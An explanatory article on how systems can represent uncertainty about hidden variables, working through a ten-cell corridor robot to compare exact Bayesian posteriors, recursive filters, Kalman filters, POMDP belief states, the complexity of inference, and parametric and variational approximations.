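# How a system can represent uncertainty about hidden variables: exact posteriors, parametric summaries, samples and single best guesses

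## What does it mean for a system to hold a belief about something hidden?

A hidden variable, or latent variable, is a quantity that affects what a system observes but that the system does not observe directly. A robot infers its position from camera images and wheel counts, for example, and a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The same evidence usually fits several values of the hidden variable, some better than others, so a system that has to act needs an internal representation of what it believes. Roboticists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have studied four kinds: the exact probability distribution over the hidden variable, a few numbers that summarise that distribution, a set of samples from it, and a single best guess.

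The probabilities in such a distribution describe the observer's information, since the robot itself is in one definite place. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about brains. It describes uncertainty as a property of an observer's beliefs, unlike the orientation of a line, and as a measure of the information the observer lacks. The observer may lack information because of ambiguity, as with the Necker cube, a line drawing that fits two different solid cubes equally well, or because of noise, as when random specks corrupt a picture. Two robots in the same spot with different sensor readings should hold different probabilities, and this doesn't mean that either has made a mistake.

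### A robot in a corridor

Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011) used Markov localization on two museum tour-guide robots. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* explains the method with the example of a robot that starts somewhere along a wall with doors and has no information about where. We can work through every step with numbers in a smaller corridor of ten cells in a row, with doors at cells 2 and 8. The hidden variable is the cell the robot occupies.

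Before any reading, the robot is somewhat more likely to be in the left half, with a probability of 0.12 for each of cells 1 to 5 and 0.08 for each of cells 6 to 10. These ten numbers add up to one and form the prior, the distribution over the hidden variable before any evidence. The robot's sensor returns either "door" or "no door". It returns "door" with probability 0.8 beside a door and, by mistake, with probability 0.1 anywhere else. The likelihood of a cell is the probability of the actual reading if the robot were in that cell. Unlike the prior, likelihoods need not add up to one across cells, and for a "door" reading they add up to 2.4.

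The prior and the sensor probabilities together make a generative model, an account of how the evidence comes about: the world picks a cell according to the prior, and the cell then produces a reading. Inference runs this account backwards, from the reading to the cell. The posterior is the distribution over the hidden variable once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(cell | "door") = P("door" | cell) × P(cell) / P("door")

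Suppose the sensor returns "door" once. The posterior probability of each cell is its prior probability times the likelihood of "door" in that cell, divided by the sum of these products over all ten cells.

| Cell | Prior | Likelihood of "door" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (door) | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.400 |
| 8 (door) | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.267 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 (each) | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
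| 6, 7, 9, 10 (each) | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.033 |

The ten products add up to 0.24, which is the probability that the model gave to a "door" reading in advance.

The two door cells now have two-thirds of the probability. The remaining third is spread over the eight cells without doors, because each had a small chance of producing a false "door" reading. The ratio of cell 2's probability to cell 8's is three to two, the same as in the prior, because the sensor responds to both doors alike. A second "door" reading from the same spot would raise their probabilities to 0.565 and 0.376 without changing that ratio. The robot has to move to tell the doors apart, because repeating the reading from the same spot cannot distinguish them.

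The robot repeats this calculation over time, using the posterior after one reading as the prior for the next. When it drives forward, the probabilities shift with it and blur a little because its wheels slip. The running result is the belief state, which is the posterior over the current hidden state given everything observed so far. Fox and colleagues point out that this method assumes earlier readings carry no further information about later ones once the robot's location is fixed. Museum visitors violate this assumption because a crowd around the robot blocks its sensors for minutes at a time, so the errors come in runs. The team had to add a filter that discards readings that probably came from people.

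A posterior is therefore correct only relative to a generative model, and the model may be wrong. If the corridor sensor actually returned a false "door" 30% of the time, the right probability for cell 2 would be 0.24, but a robot that assumed 10% would calculate 0.40 without making any arithmetic error. Walker and colleagues allow that an animal or person may also assume a model that differs from the true one, and may leave out variables or simplify the shapes of the distributions when the true model is too complex for exact inference.

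### Four ways to hold the same belief

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, list ways a system might represent a distribution: in full, as random samples, as parameters such as its mean and variance, or as just its most likely value.

A robot that keeps the exact posterior stores all ten numbers in the table. A parametric summary is a few numbers that specify one distribution from a fixed family. Here the mean is 4.65 and the standard deviation is 2.91, which specify a bell curve that peaks between cells 4 and 5, where there is no door. Samples are possible values of the hidden variable, each drawn with its posterior probability. Ten draws might be 2, 8, 2, 5, 2, 8, 1, 2, 8, 7, and the share of draws that land on a cell approximates its probability. A point estimate is a single value in place of a distribution. The maximum a posteriori (MAP)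 estimate is the value at which the posterior is highest, in this case cell 2, and it doesn't record the 0.6 probability that the robot is somewhere else.

Roboticists use several of these representations in practice. *The Revisiting Problem in Mobile Robot Map Building* (2012) lists bell curves (alone or in mixtures), grids and samples as ways to represent a posterior over a robot's location. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) starts its chapter on approximate methods with the bell curve, then covers grids and samples. Fox and colleagues chose a grid, with cells 10 to 40 centimetres apart, because a single bell curve cannot have two separate peaks. The best choice for a robot also depends on the consequences of right and wrong moves.

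How uncertain the robot is depends on the measure used. Walker and colleagues describe two common ones. The standard deviation grows with the distance between the plausible values, while entropy depends only on how widely the probability is spread among them, not on where they lie. In the corridor, a single "door" reading lowers the entropy from 3.29 to 2.56 bits, so the reading was informative. But it raises the standard deviation from 2.83 to 2.91 cells, because the two doors are far apart. A system that kept only a mean and a standard deviation would register the reading as a slight loss of certainty.

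Researchers disagree about whether a single best guess counts as a belief. In *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) require the brain's approximation to the posterior to be a proper distribution, which excludes a single best guess. Lippl and colleagues also exclude it from their definition, though they grant that a system may compute a MAP estimate from a prior and a likelihood, using fully probabilistic steps, and then keep only that estimate. Whether or not it counts as a belief, a single best guess is the natural alternative to the other three representations, since many working systems store nothing more.

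### Uncertainty about the state and about the weights

The corridor robot treats 0.8 and 0.1 as exact, but someone had to measure them, and if they came from a few dozen trials, they are uncertain too. The ten probabilities represent the robot's uncertainty about where it is now, not this uncertainty about its model of the corridor.

In an artificial neural network the same division runs between weights and activations. The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed, while the activations are numbers that the network computes anew for each input. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes two separate inference problems for any predictor. One is learning the hidden structure of the process that produces the data, and the other is inferring from a finite stretch of data which state that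 process is currently in. Haefner and colleagues describe a similar division in the brain, where the connections between neurons store what an animal has learned and neural activity carries the recent evidence.

One can apply Bayes' rule to the weights as well. The result is a posterior over all possible settings of the network given its training data, and the network's forecast becomes an average over those settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. Statisticians call such an average the posterior predictive. The corridor has one too: averaged over the ten cells, the probability that the next reading from the same spot is again "door" comes to 0.567. For a network with weights w, training data D, input x and output y, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) writes the average as

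p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

As the training data grow without limit, the posterior over weights concentrates on one setting and uncertainty about the weights vanishes, but uncertainty about the state can remain. A robot that knows its sensor's error rates exactly still assigns probability 0.40 to cell 2 and 0.267 to cell 8 after one reading, and more past experience with the sensor would not show which door it is beside today.

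Nobody can compute the posterior over weights for any but the simplest networks. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) explains that standard training instead searches for the single setting of the weights that makes the training data most probable or, with a prior on the weights, for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. Both are point estimates, but the trained network still outputs a distribution, such as a probability for each possible label of an image.

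A network's activations may also carry a distribution. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. In such a model, the hidden state changes with fixed probabilities and emits visible symbols. They then fitted a linear map from the network's residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers at each position that the layers read from and add to, to the exact belief state for that position. The map reproduced the belief states closely. So a network can keep a point estimate in its weights while its activations represent a distribution. Similarly, the corridor robot has two fixed sensor probabilities, with no error bars, and ten probabilities that change with every reading.

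### Information that a system holds but does not use

The experimenters, not the transformer, computed that linear map. Being able to compute something from a system's internal state is poor evidence that the system represents it. Haefner and colleagues use the retina as an example. The light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye carry all the information vision has to go on, so anyone with a generative model and enough computing power could derive a posterior from their activity. Haefner and colleagues still do not count the retina as representing one. Similarly, in the corridor, all ten probabilities can be computed from a memory that stores only the word "door", given the prior and the sensor probabilities, but it would be odd to call that word a distribution over the corridor's cells.

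An ideal observer could infer a distribution over a car's speed from the firing rate of a neuron that fires in proportion to that speed. If this were enough to make the neuron's representation probabilistic, every representation would be probabilistic, a problem Lippl and colleagues call pan-probabilism.

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) revisits a test in which researchers trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, froze it, and built it into a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that this doesn't show the frozen part supplied a posterior. A part that merely copied its inputs would also pass, since the raw cues contain everything the posterior depends on. They call the mistake of inferring a posterior from such a result the readout fallacy.

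Beliefs can be decoded accurately from a network that may have learned nothing in particular about them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested small transformers on a hidden Markov model with four states. When the symbols gave a moderate amount of information about the state, a linear map recovered the exact beliefs from a trained network with an average error of 0.0246, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. The error was 0.0247 from an identical but untrained network, and 0.0114 from a plain list of the last four symbols. This does not contradict the finding by Shai and colleagues that the match to the belief states improved steadily over training, but it shows that a good fit proves little without comparisons to an untrained network and to the recent symbols.

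Haefner and colleagues therefore require a mapping from patterns of activity to probability distributions, and they require later computations to follow the rules of probability under that same mapping. Suppose a register in the robot's memory represents the 0.40 probability that the robot is at cell 2. If the robot gets another "door" reading, it must multiply that number by 0.8 and rescale it along with the numbers for the other cells. If a later step instead depends on whether the robot is in the left half of the corridor, that step must add the probabilities for the five left-hand cells and get 0.60. If later steps do neither, the register holds a number that only happens to equal a probability.

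*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) argues that the evidence that a system uses information has to be causal, because use is a causal notion. An experimenter changes the internal state and checks whether the information that reaches later processes changes too. *Use and usability* (2026) cites the standard example, a region of the monkey brain called MT whose activity varies with the direction of moving dots. Intervening on MT alters the monkey's decisions about that direction. If a region carried the same information but disturbing it had no effect, it would not, on this view, represent direction. For the robot, the experiment would be to swap the numbers for cells 2 and 8 in memory and see whether that changes where it drives.

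Such an experiment could also show that the robot uses less than it stores. If it looks up only which of the ten numbers is largest, then lowering the 0.40 to 0.30 and sharing the difference among the other cells doesn't change its behavior. The robot then stores an exact posterior but uses it only as a point estimate.

Lippl and colleagues point out a problem that remains even when a system clearly uses its internal state. Any behaviour is correct Bayesian inference under some generative model. A robot that drives off as if cell 8 were likelier than cell 2 may be handling probabilities badly, or it may be handling them correctly with a prior that favours the right-hand side, and we cannot tell which from a single task. Researchers have proposed several formal criteria for telling them apart, most of which require the same internal state to work in new tasks or under new kinds of noise.

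## When can a system compute the exact posterior?

The corridor robot could calculate its exact posterior because it had only ten cells to consider. It can keep doing so as it moves and takes more readings, because each update starts from the previous posterior. Exact calculation also works for some continuous quantities, if the distributions have a convenient mathematical form. With many hidden variables, it can require too much computation to be practical, depending on how the variables are connected.

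### The recursive filter

The recursive filter updates a belief state in three steps. First it predicts, moving probability from each state to the states that could follow it. Then it multiplies each state's probability by how likely the new evidence is in that state and normalises, as the robot did with its first "door" reading.

Suppose the robot rolls three cells to the left without wheel slip after its single "door" reading. Its bumper signals if and only if the robot hits a wall, and this time the bumper stays silent. A robot that started in cell 1, 2 or 3 would have hit the left-hand wall, so the prediction needs an extra state, "stopped by the wall", alongside the ten cells.

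| State after rolling | Starting cell | Predicted probability | Likelihood of silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the wall | 1, 2 or 3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 4 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Cell 2 | 5 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Cells 3 and 4 (each) | 6 and 7 | 0.033 | 1 | 0.067 |
| Cell 5 | 8 | 0.267 | 1 | 0.533 |
| Cells 6 and 7 (each) | 9 and 10 | 0.033 | 1 | 0.067 |

Half of the probability was on starting cells that the silence rules out, so normalising doubles the probability of each remaining starting cell. The probability that the robot started at cell 8 rises from 0.267 to 0.533, and the robot is now most likely in cell 5. Cell 2, previously the most likely position, is ruled out as a starting point.

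The model includes the extra state because the bumper's signal depends on where the robot started as well as where it ended up, while the standard filter assumes that a reading depends only on the state after the move. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that adding states can convert a model whose readings also depend on the starting state into one that meets the standard assumption.

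They also work through a case in which movement is unreliable. Four squares lie in a row, with a goal in the third. A command to go east moves the robot east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, and the robot stays where it is if it runs into the end of the row. It sees the goal only when it is on it. The robot starts with equal probability in each of the other three squares, tries to go east and doesn't see the goal. Before the observation is used, the probabilities after the move are 0.067 for square 1, 0.300 for square 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.300 for square 4. Because the robot didn't see the goal, the goal's probability becomes 0, and normalising gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second attempt with the same outcome, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Square 1 keeps some probability however often this is repeated, because every attempt might have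 failed.

### The forward algorithm

For a hidden Markov model (HMM), the recursive filter is known as the forward algorithm. Write T(i, j) for the probability that state j follows state i, and E(j, o) for the probability that state j emits symbol o. After the symbols o₁ to oₜ, the algorithm has calculated for each state j

αₜ(j) = E(j, oₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) T(i, j)

starting from α₁(j), which is the prior probability of j times E(j, o₁). The sum over i is the prediction, and the factor E(j, oₜ) weighs it by the evidence. The number αₜ(j) is the probability of seeing exactly these symbols and ending in state j, so dividing by the total over all states gives the belief state. The update that Kaelbling and colleagues give has the same form, except that both sets of probabilities also depend on the agent's action.

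The sum of the α values over all states is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence of symbols. The α values of a long sequence become too small for a computer to store, so in practice a program normalises them at every step and multiplies the normalisers together to recover the sequence's probability. In the corridor the normalisers are 0.24 for the "door" reading and 0.5 for the silent bumper, so the model gave the pair a probability of 0.12 in advance.

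With K hidden states, one step takes K² multiplications for the prediction and K for the evidence, or 110 when K is ten. The computation and memory needed per step stay the same however long the sequence gets. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the belief is a vector of K numbers, and the space of beliefs does not expand over time. Adding up the probabilities of every path the hidden state could have taken would involve 10²⁰ paths for ten states and 20 symbols, while the forward algorithm needs about 2,200 multiplications. It can merge all the paths that end in the same state because, in an HMM, what happens next depends only on the current state.

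### Continuous quantities

If the hidden variable is continuous, such as a distance or an error rate, the belief state is a curve and the sums become integrals. Most of these integrals have no formula. In some cases, statisticians avoid the problem by using a conjugate prior, which is a prior from the same family of distributions as the posterior. An update then only changes the distribution's parameters.

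An example is θ, the sensor's probability of returning "door" beside a door. Suppose an engineer tests the sensor 40 times beside a door and gets 32 "door" readings. The likelihood of these results is proportional to θ³²(1 − θ)⁸. The beta family consists of curves proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so multiplying one of them by the likelihood gives another, with 32 added to a and 8 added to b. A flat prior (a = b = 1) therefore leads to a posterior with a = 33 and b = 9. Its mean is 0.786 and its standard deviation is 0.063, so the true probability could easily be 0.75 or 0.85 rather than the 0.8 that the robot treats as exact. The values of a and b specify this posterior exactly, so a system needs to store only those two numbers.

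Conjugacy takes care of the evidence but not of the prediction. If the sensor also drifted by a random amount each day, the distribution over θ would generally stop being a beta curve. The Kalman filter handles both steps for a hidden quantity that changes linearly, with measurements that depend linearly on it and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in both. Consider a robot in an open hall whose position has mean m and variance P. It drives a distance u, and its wheels add noise with variance q. A range-finder then measures the position as z, with noise of variance r. The prediction is

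m′ = m + u and P′ = P + q

and the evidence changes it to

m″ = m′ + G(z − m′) and P″ = (1 − G)P′, where G = P′ / (P′ + r)

Suppose the robot starts with a mean of 5 metres and a variance of 0.3, drives 2 metres with q = 0.1, and measures 7.5 metres with r = 0.1. The prediction has mean 7 and variance 0.4. The gain, G, is 0.8, so the estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the measurement. The new mean is 7.4 and the new variance is 0.08. With a noisier range-finder, the gain would be smaller and the estimate would move less.

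The result is exact because adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian quantity gives another Gaussian, and the product of two Gaussian curves is proportional to a Gaussian curve. For a state with d components, the filter stores d means and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 5,150 numbers when d is 100. The method fails when the evidence favours two separate places, as the "door" reading does. Kaelbling and colleagues reject the Kalman filter for a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor.

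### Why the belief state is enough for acting

Kaelbling and colleagues study agents in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent's actions change a hidden state with known probabilities, each observation depends on the state with known probabilities, and each action in each state earns a known reward. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. Its history of actions and observations grows with every step, but the belief state, which is the posterior distribution over the hidden state, is a sufficient statistic for that history. An agent with the correct belief state therefore gains nothing by also remembering the history.

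If two agents have the same belief state, a plan that is best for one is best for the other, even if their histories differ. Any action has the same expected immediate reward for both, since this is the average of the rewards in each state, weighted by the belief. Each possible next observation also has the same probability for both, and after the same observation the filter gives them the same new belief state. The same argument applies at each later step, so any plan has the same expected total reward for both agents. For example, a robot that reads "door" and then "no door" from one spot has the same belief state as a robot that gets the readings in the opposite order, because the filter multiplies by the same likelihoods in either order.

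Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied how to control a process whose state the controller sees imperfectly. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Charlotte Striebel with proving at about the same time that the belief state is sufficient for a wide class of control problems.

The result lets an agent replace a problem about hidden states with one about belief states, which it can observe perfectly. There are infinitely many belief states, though, so the agent cannot list the best action for each. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that when a finite number of steps remain, the best achievable expected reward is a convex function of the probabilities, made up of straight pieces. Suppose there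 are two hidden states, A and B, and the agent assigns probability p to A. One plan gives a reward of 10 in A and nothing in B, so its expected reward is 10p. Another gives 10 in B and nothing in A, so its expected reward is 10(1 − p). A cautious plan gives 6 in either state. Plotted against p, each plan's expected reward is a straight line, and the best plan at any p is the one whose line is highest. The cautious plan is best for p between 0.4 and 0.6, and one of the other two is best outside that range, so a finite list of plans covers every belief state.

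The list of possible plans can be very long, because a plan for several steps has to specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five. Kaelbling and colleagues describe algorithms that discard plans that are never the best, and in practice few plans usually remain. But an agent that can easily compute its exact belief state may still find it hard to work out the best action.

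The belief state is sufficient for optimal action, but an agent can sometimes manage without it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that once an agent has chosen a plan, it can carry it out by reacting to each observation, without updating a belief state. The claim that the belief state is sufficient also assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities in the model. A robot that is unsure of its sensor's error rate has to treat that rate as another hidden variable, which makes the belief state larger.

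### Where exact calculation becomes too expensive

Each hidden variable multiplies the number of possible states. A joint distribution over n yes-or-no variables gives a probability to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of values. Since the probabilities add up to one, specifying the distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for ten variables and more than a billion for thirty. If the corridor robot also had to track whether each of 20 doors elsewhere in the building was open, there would be about 10.5 million states instead of ten. A forward step that considered every pair of states would take about 10¹⁴ multiplications.

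If the variables were independent, the robot could avoid the problem by storing one number for each door, but evidence tends to make them dependent. Suppose the doors at cells 2 and 8 are each open with probability one half, independently of each other, and the robot knows that it is beside one of them but not which. Seeing an open door rules out the possibility that both are shut, which had probability one quarter beforehand. The doors' states are now statistically dependent on each other and on the robot's position.

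Rodriguez, Parr and Koller write that the full belief state is intractable to compute or even represent in large problems, but that an approximate one stays fairly close to it in many settings. Haefner and colleagues expect the brain to face the same difficulty, which is why theories of how it computes with probabilities often include an approximation.

A Bayesian network is a more compact way to write down a joint distribution. It is a graph with arrows from parent variables to the variables that directly depend on them. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need no more than 240 numbers, compared with about a billion for a full joint table. But calculating a posterior from this compact description can still be hard.

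Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof works by writing a logic puzzle as a network. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)". Let A, B and C each be true with probability one half, add a variable for each bracket that is true exactly when the bracket is, and add a final variable F that is true exactly when all the brackets are. Two of the eight combinations satisfy the formula, so F is true with probability 0.25. For any such formula, the probability of F is above zero exactly when a solution exists. An algorithm that could quickly calculate the probability of F could therefore quickly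 decide whether a formula has a solution, which is one of the hardest problems in NP.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a posterior probability in an arbitrary network to within a guaranteed error is NP-hard. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, by Poole and Mackworth, this holds for any absolute error below 0.5. Guaranteeing an error just below 0.5 is a weak requirement, since a program that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5.

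Using such an estimator to solve the puzzle shows why even this much is hard. We first estimate the probability that A is true given that F is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability must be above zero, so some solution has A true. If the estimate is below 0.5, some solution has A false. We set A accordingly and, with A fixed at that value, do the same for B and then C. In the example, the true probability for A is 0.5, so the estimator might return 0.7, and we set A to true. The probability that B is true is then zero, so the estimate has to be below 0.5 and we set B to false. C comes out true in the same way, and the three values solve the formula. For a formula with n variables, n rough estimates are enough to find a solution if there is one. Huggins adds that randomised algorithms face the same difficulty unless they can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few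 complexity theorists believe.

All of this assumes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the conjecture was still open as of late November 2026 and that most computer scientists believed it.

A related result needs no unproved assumption. Suppose a robot has n sensor readings from n people and doesn't know which reading came from whom. To normalise its posterior over the possible matchings, it needs the product of n likelihoods for each matching, summed over all matchings. For 20 people there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings. This sum is called the permanent of the table of likelihoods. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that no circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of operations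 polynomial in n, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The forward algorithm uses only these operations until it normalises. Computers can also do other things, such as compare numbers, so the proofs don't settle P versus NP.

### What the hardness results mean for structured problems

The NP-hardness theorems concern algorithms that must work on every possible network. They do not show that any particular network is hard, and many useful ones are easy. Difficulty also depends on the question. In the puzzle network, the probability of A is 0.5 before any evidence, but it is hard to calculate given that F is true.

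Whether exact inference is feasible depends mostly on how densely the variables are connected. The usual measure is treewidth, roughly the number of variables an algorithm has to consider at once. An HMM is a chain, so its treewidth is one regardless of its length. A grid of 30 by 30 variables has a treewidth of at least 30, so with yes-or-no variables the standard algorithms need tables with more than a billion entries. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the running time of the standard exact method grows exponentially with treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. Practitioners therefore try to give each variable few parents.

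Kwisthout and colleagues also prove, conversely, that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks of large treewidth can run in polynomial time unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis is that the time needed to solve logic puzzles like the one above grows exponentially with the number of variables, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Their result leaves open the possibility that some other structural property makes particular classes of highly connected networks easy.

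The difficulty of approximate inference also depends on how extreme the probabilities are. The puzzle network contains variables that are completely determined by their parents, and the hardness proofs depend on probabilities at or near zero and one. Huggins describes a later result, by Dagum and Luby in 1997, that gives a fast randomised approximation for networks without such extremes. For each value of each variable, one divides its highest probability under any setting of the parents by its lowest. The largest of these ratios must not grow faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. The corridor's door sensor meets this condition, with a largest ratio of eight, but the perfect bumper doesn't, because the probability of silence is one in some states and zero in others. A robot with ten cells can still calculate its posterior exactly, but in a large network, many perfect sensors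 could make even a rough estimate hard to get.

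## What does a parametric summary keep, and what does it lose?

A system that cannot calculate the exact posterior, or has no room to store it, can keep a parametric summary instead. For the corridor robot after its first "door" reading, the summary was a bell curve (Gaussian) with mean 4.65 and standard deviation 2.91. Cutting the curve off at the ends of the corridor and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to one gives the right-hand column.

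| Cell | Exact posterior | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.069 |
| 2 (door) | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.129 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.151 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 0.136 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.110 |
| 8 (door) | 0.267 | 0.078 |
| 9 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

The curve gives the two door cells a total probability of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.67. A robot relying on the curve would therefore expect another "door" reading from the same spot with probability 0.225 instead of 0.567.

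The mean and standard deviation are enough to answer some questions exactly. If there is a charger at cell 1, the expected squared distance to it is 21.8, whether the robot computes it from the ten exact probabilities or from the mean and standard deviation alone. The same is true of any quantity that depends only on the average position and the average squared position. The summary loses everything else about the posterior, including the fact that it has two peaks.

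### Natural and mean parameters

Most of the families that people use for such summaries are exponential families. *Conjugate-Computation Variational Inference* (2017) gives the general form as

q(z) = h(z) exp(η · T(z) − A(η))

Here T(z) is a fixed list of functions of the hidden variable z, known as sufficient statistics, and h(z) is a fixed factor, often just 1. The natural parameters, η, are the weights on those functions, and A(η) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², and the natural parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The mean parameters are the averages of the statistics under the distribution, here the averages of z and z². If no statistic is redundant, each member of the family has exactly one set of natural parameters and one set of mean parameters, so a system could store either.

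Combining independent pieces of evidence means multiplying probabilities, which adds the exponents in the formula and so adds the natural parameters. The robot in the open hall had a prediction with mean 7 metres and variance 0.4, and a range-finder reading of 7.5 metres with noise variance 0.1. Up to a constant factor, the natural parameters here are the precision, which is one over the variance, and the precision times the mean. They are 2.5 and 17.5 for the prediction, and 10 and 75 for the reading. The sums are 12.5 and 92.5, which give a variance of 0.08 and a mean of 7.4, the same as the Kalman filter's result.

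Averaging out a variable is simpler with the mean parameters. Before that reading, the robot had driven 2 metres from a starting point with mean 5 and variance 0.3, and its wheels had added noise with variance 0.1. It predicts its new position by averaging over the possible starting points. The average of z rises from 5 to 7. The average of z² rises from 25.3 to 25.3 + 4 × 5 + 4 + 0.1 = 49.4, which gives a variance of 0.4 around the mean of 7. Both updates only multiply the old averages by constants and add. The precision falls from 3.33 to 2.5, and calculating that change requires reciprocals. Haefner and colleagues trace all the complexity of the Kalman filter's equations to switching between the two sets of parameters. Two of the main theories of how neurons encode probabilities differ over which set the neurons represent.

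Converting from one set to the other takes a line of arithmetic for a single bell curve, but in general it is the hard step. Suppose thirty yes-or-no variables influence one another in pairs. Thirty weights for the variables and 435 for the pairs specify their joint distribution exactly, and new evidence about one variable changes just one weight. But the probability that a particular variable is true is a mean parameter, and calculating it from the weights by brute force takes a sum over about a billion combinations. *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (2013) points out that in networks of this kind, finding the mean parameters means finding the probabilities of all the individual variables and linked groups, which takes too much computation to do exactly when connections are dense. A system can therefore store a distribution compactly and still be unable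 to answer simple questions about it. *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation* (2024) calls a family tractable only if the conversions in both directions can be computed efficiently.

### Variational inference

In the corridor we took the mean and standard deviation from the exact posterior, but a system that needs a summary usually doesn't have the exact posterior. Variational inference is a way to find a good member of a family without it. Let x be the evidence, z the hidden variable and q(z) any candidate distribution. The joint probability p(x, z) is the prior times the likelihood, and it is usually easy to calculate for any one value of z. The hard part is p(x), the total over all values. For every q,

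log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is an average over values of z drawn from q, and KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | x)] is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. When we add the two averages, log q(z) cancels. What remains is log p(x, z) − log p(z | x), which equals log p(x) for every z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term can never exceed log p(x) and is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since log p(x) doesn't depend on q, every increase in the bound reduces the KL divergence by the same amount. A program can therefore improve the fit to the posterior without ever calculating it, by using only the joint probability to adjust q and raise the bound. According to *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2024), when the average has no formula, programs estimate it and its slope from random draws from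 q.

We can check this in the corridor, where we know p(x). The probability of the first "door" reading was 0.24, so log₂ p(x) = −2.06. Suppose q puts all its probability on cell 2. The joint probability of cell 2 and a "door" reading is 0.096, and log q is zero there, so the bound is log₂ 0.096 = −3.38. The gap between log₂ p(x) and the bound is 1.32 bits, which equals the KL divergence from this q to the exact posterior, log₂(1/0.4).

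### The two directions of KL divergence

KL(q ‖ p) is an average over the approximation q. It becomes large if q puts probability where the posterior p has almost none, but it may stay small if q leaves out a whole peak. KL(p ‖ q) is an average over the posterior, so it becomes large if q leaves out places where the posterior has probability. If q belongs to an exponential family, KL(p ‖ q) equals A(η) − η · E_p[T(z)] plus a constant. Setting the slope with respect to η to zero shows that the best fit has the same mean parameters, E[T(z)], as the posterior. The bell curve that minimizes KL(p ‖ q) therefore has the posterior's mean and variance.

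After a second "door" reading, the corridor posterior is 0.565 at cell 2 and 0.376 at cell 8, with about 0.06 spread over the other eight cells. The table compares two bell curves, both restricted to the ten cells. The narrow curve is fitted only to the peak at cell 2. The broad curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the posterior.

| Approximation q | KL(q ‖ p), bits | KL(p ‖ q), bits |
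|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mean 2, standard deviation 0.35 | 0.78 | 86 |
| Broad: mean 4.44, standard deviation 2.94 | 2.78 | 2.03 |

Minimising KL(q ‖ p) gives a narrow curve over one peak, while minimising KL(p ‖ q) gives a broad curve covering both. Nearly all of the 86 bits come from cell 8, where the narrow curve's probability is about 10⁻⁶⁵.

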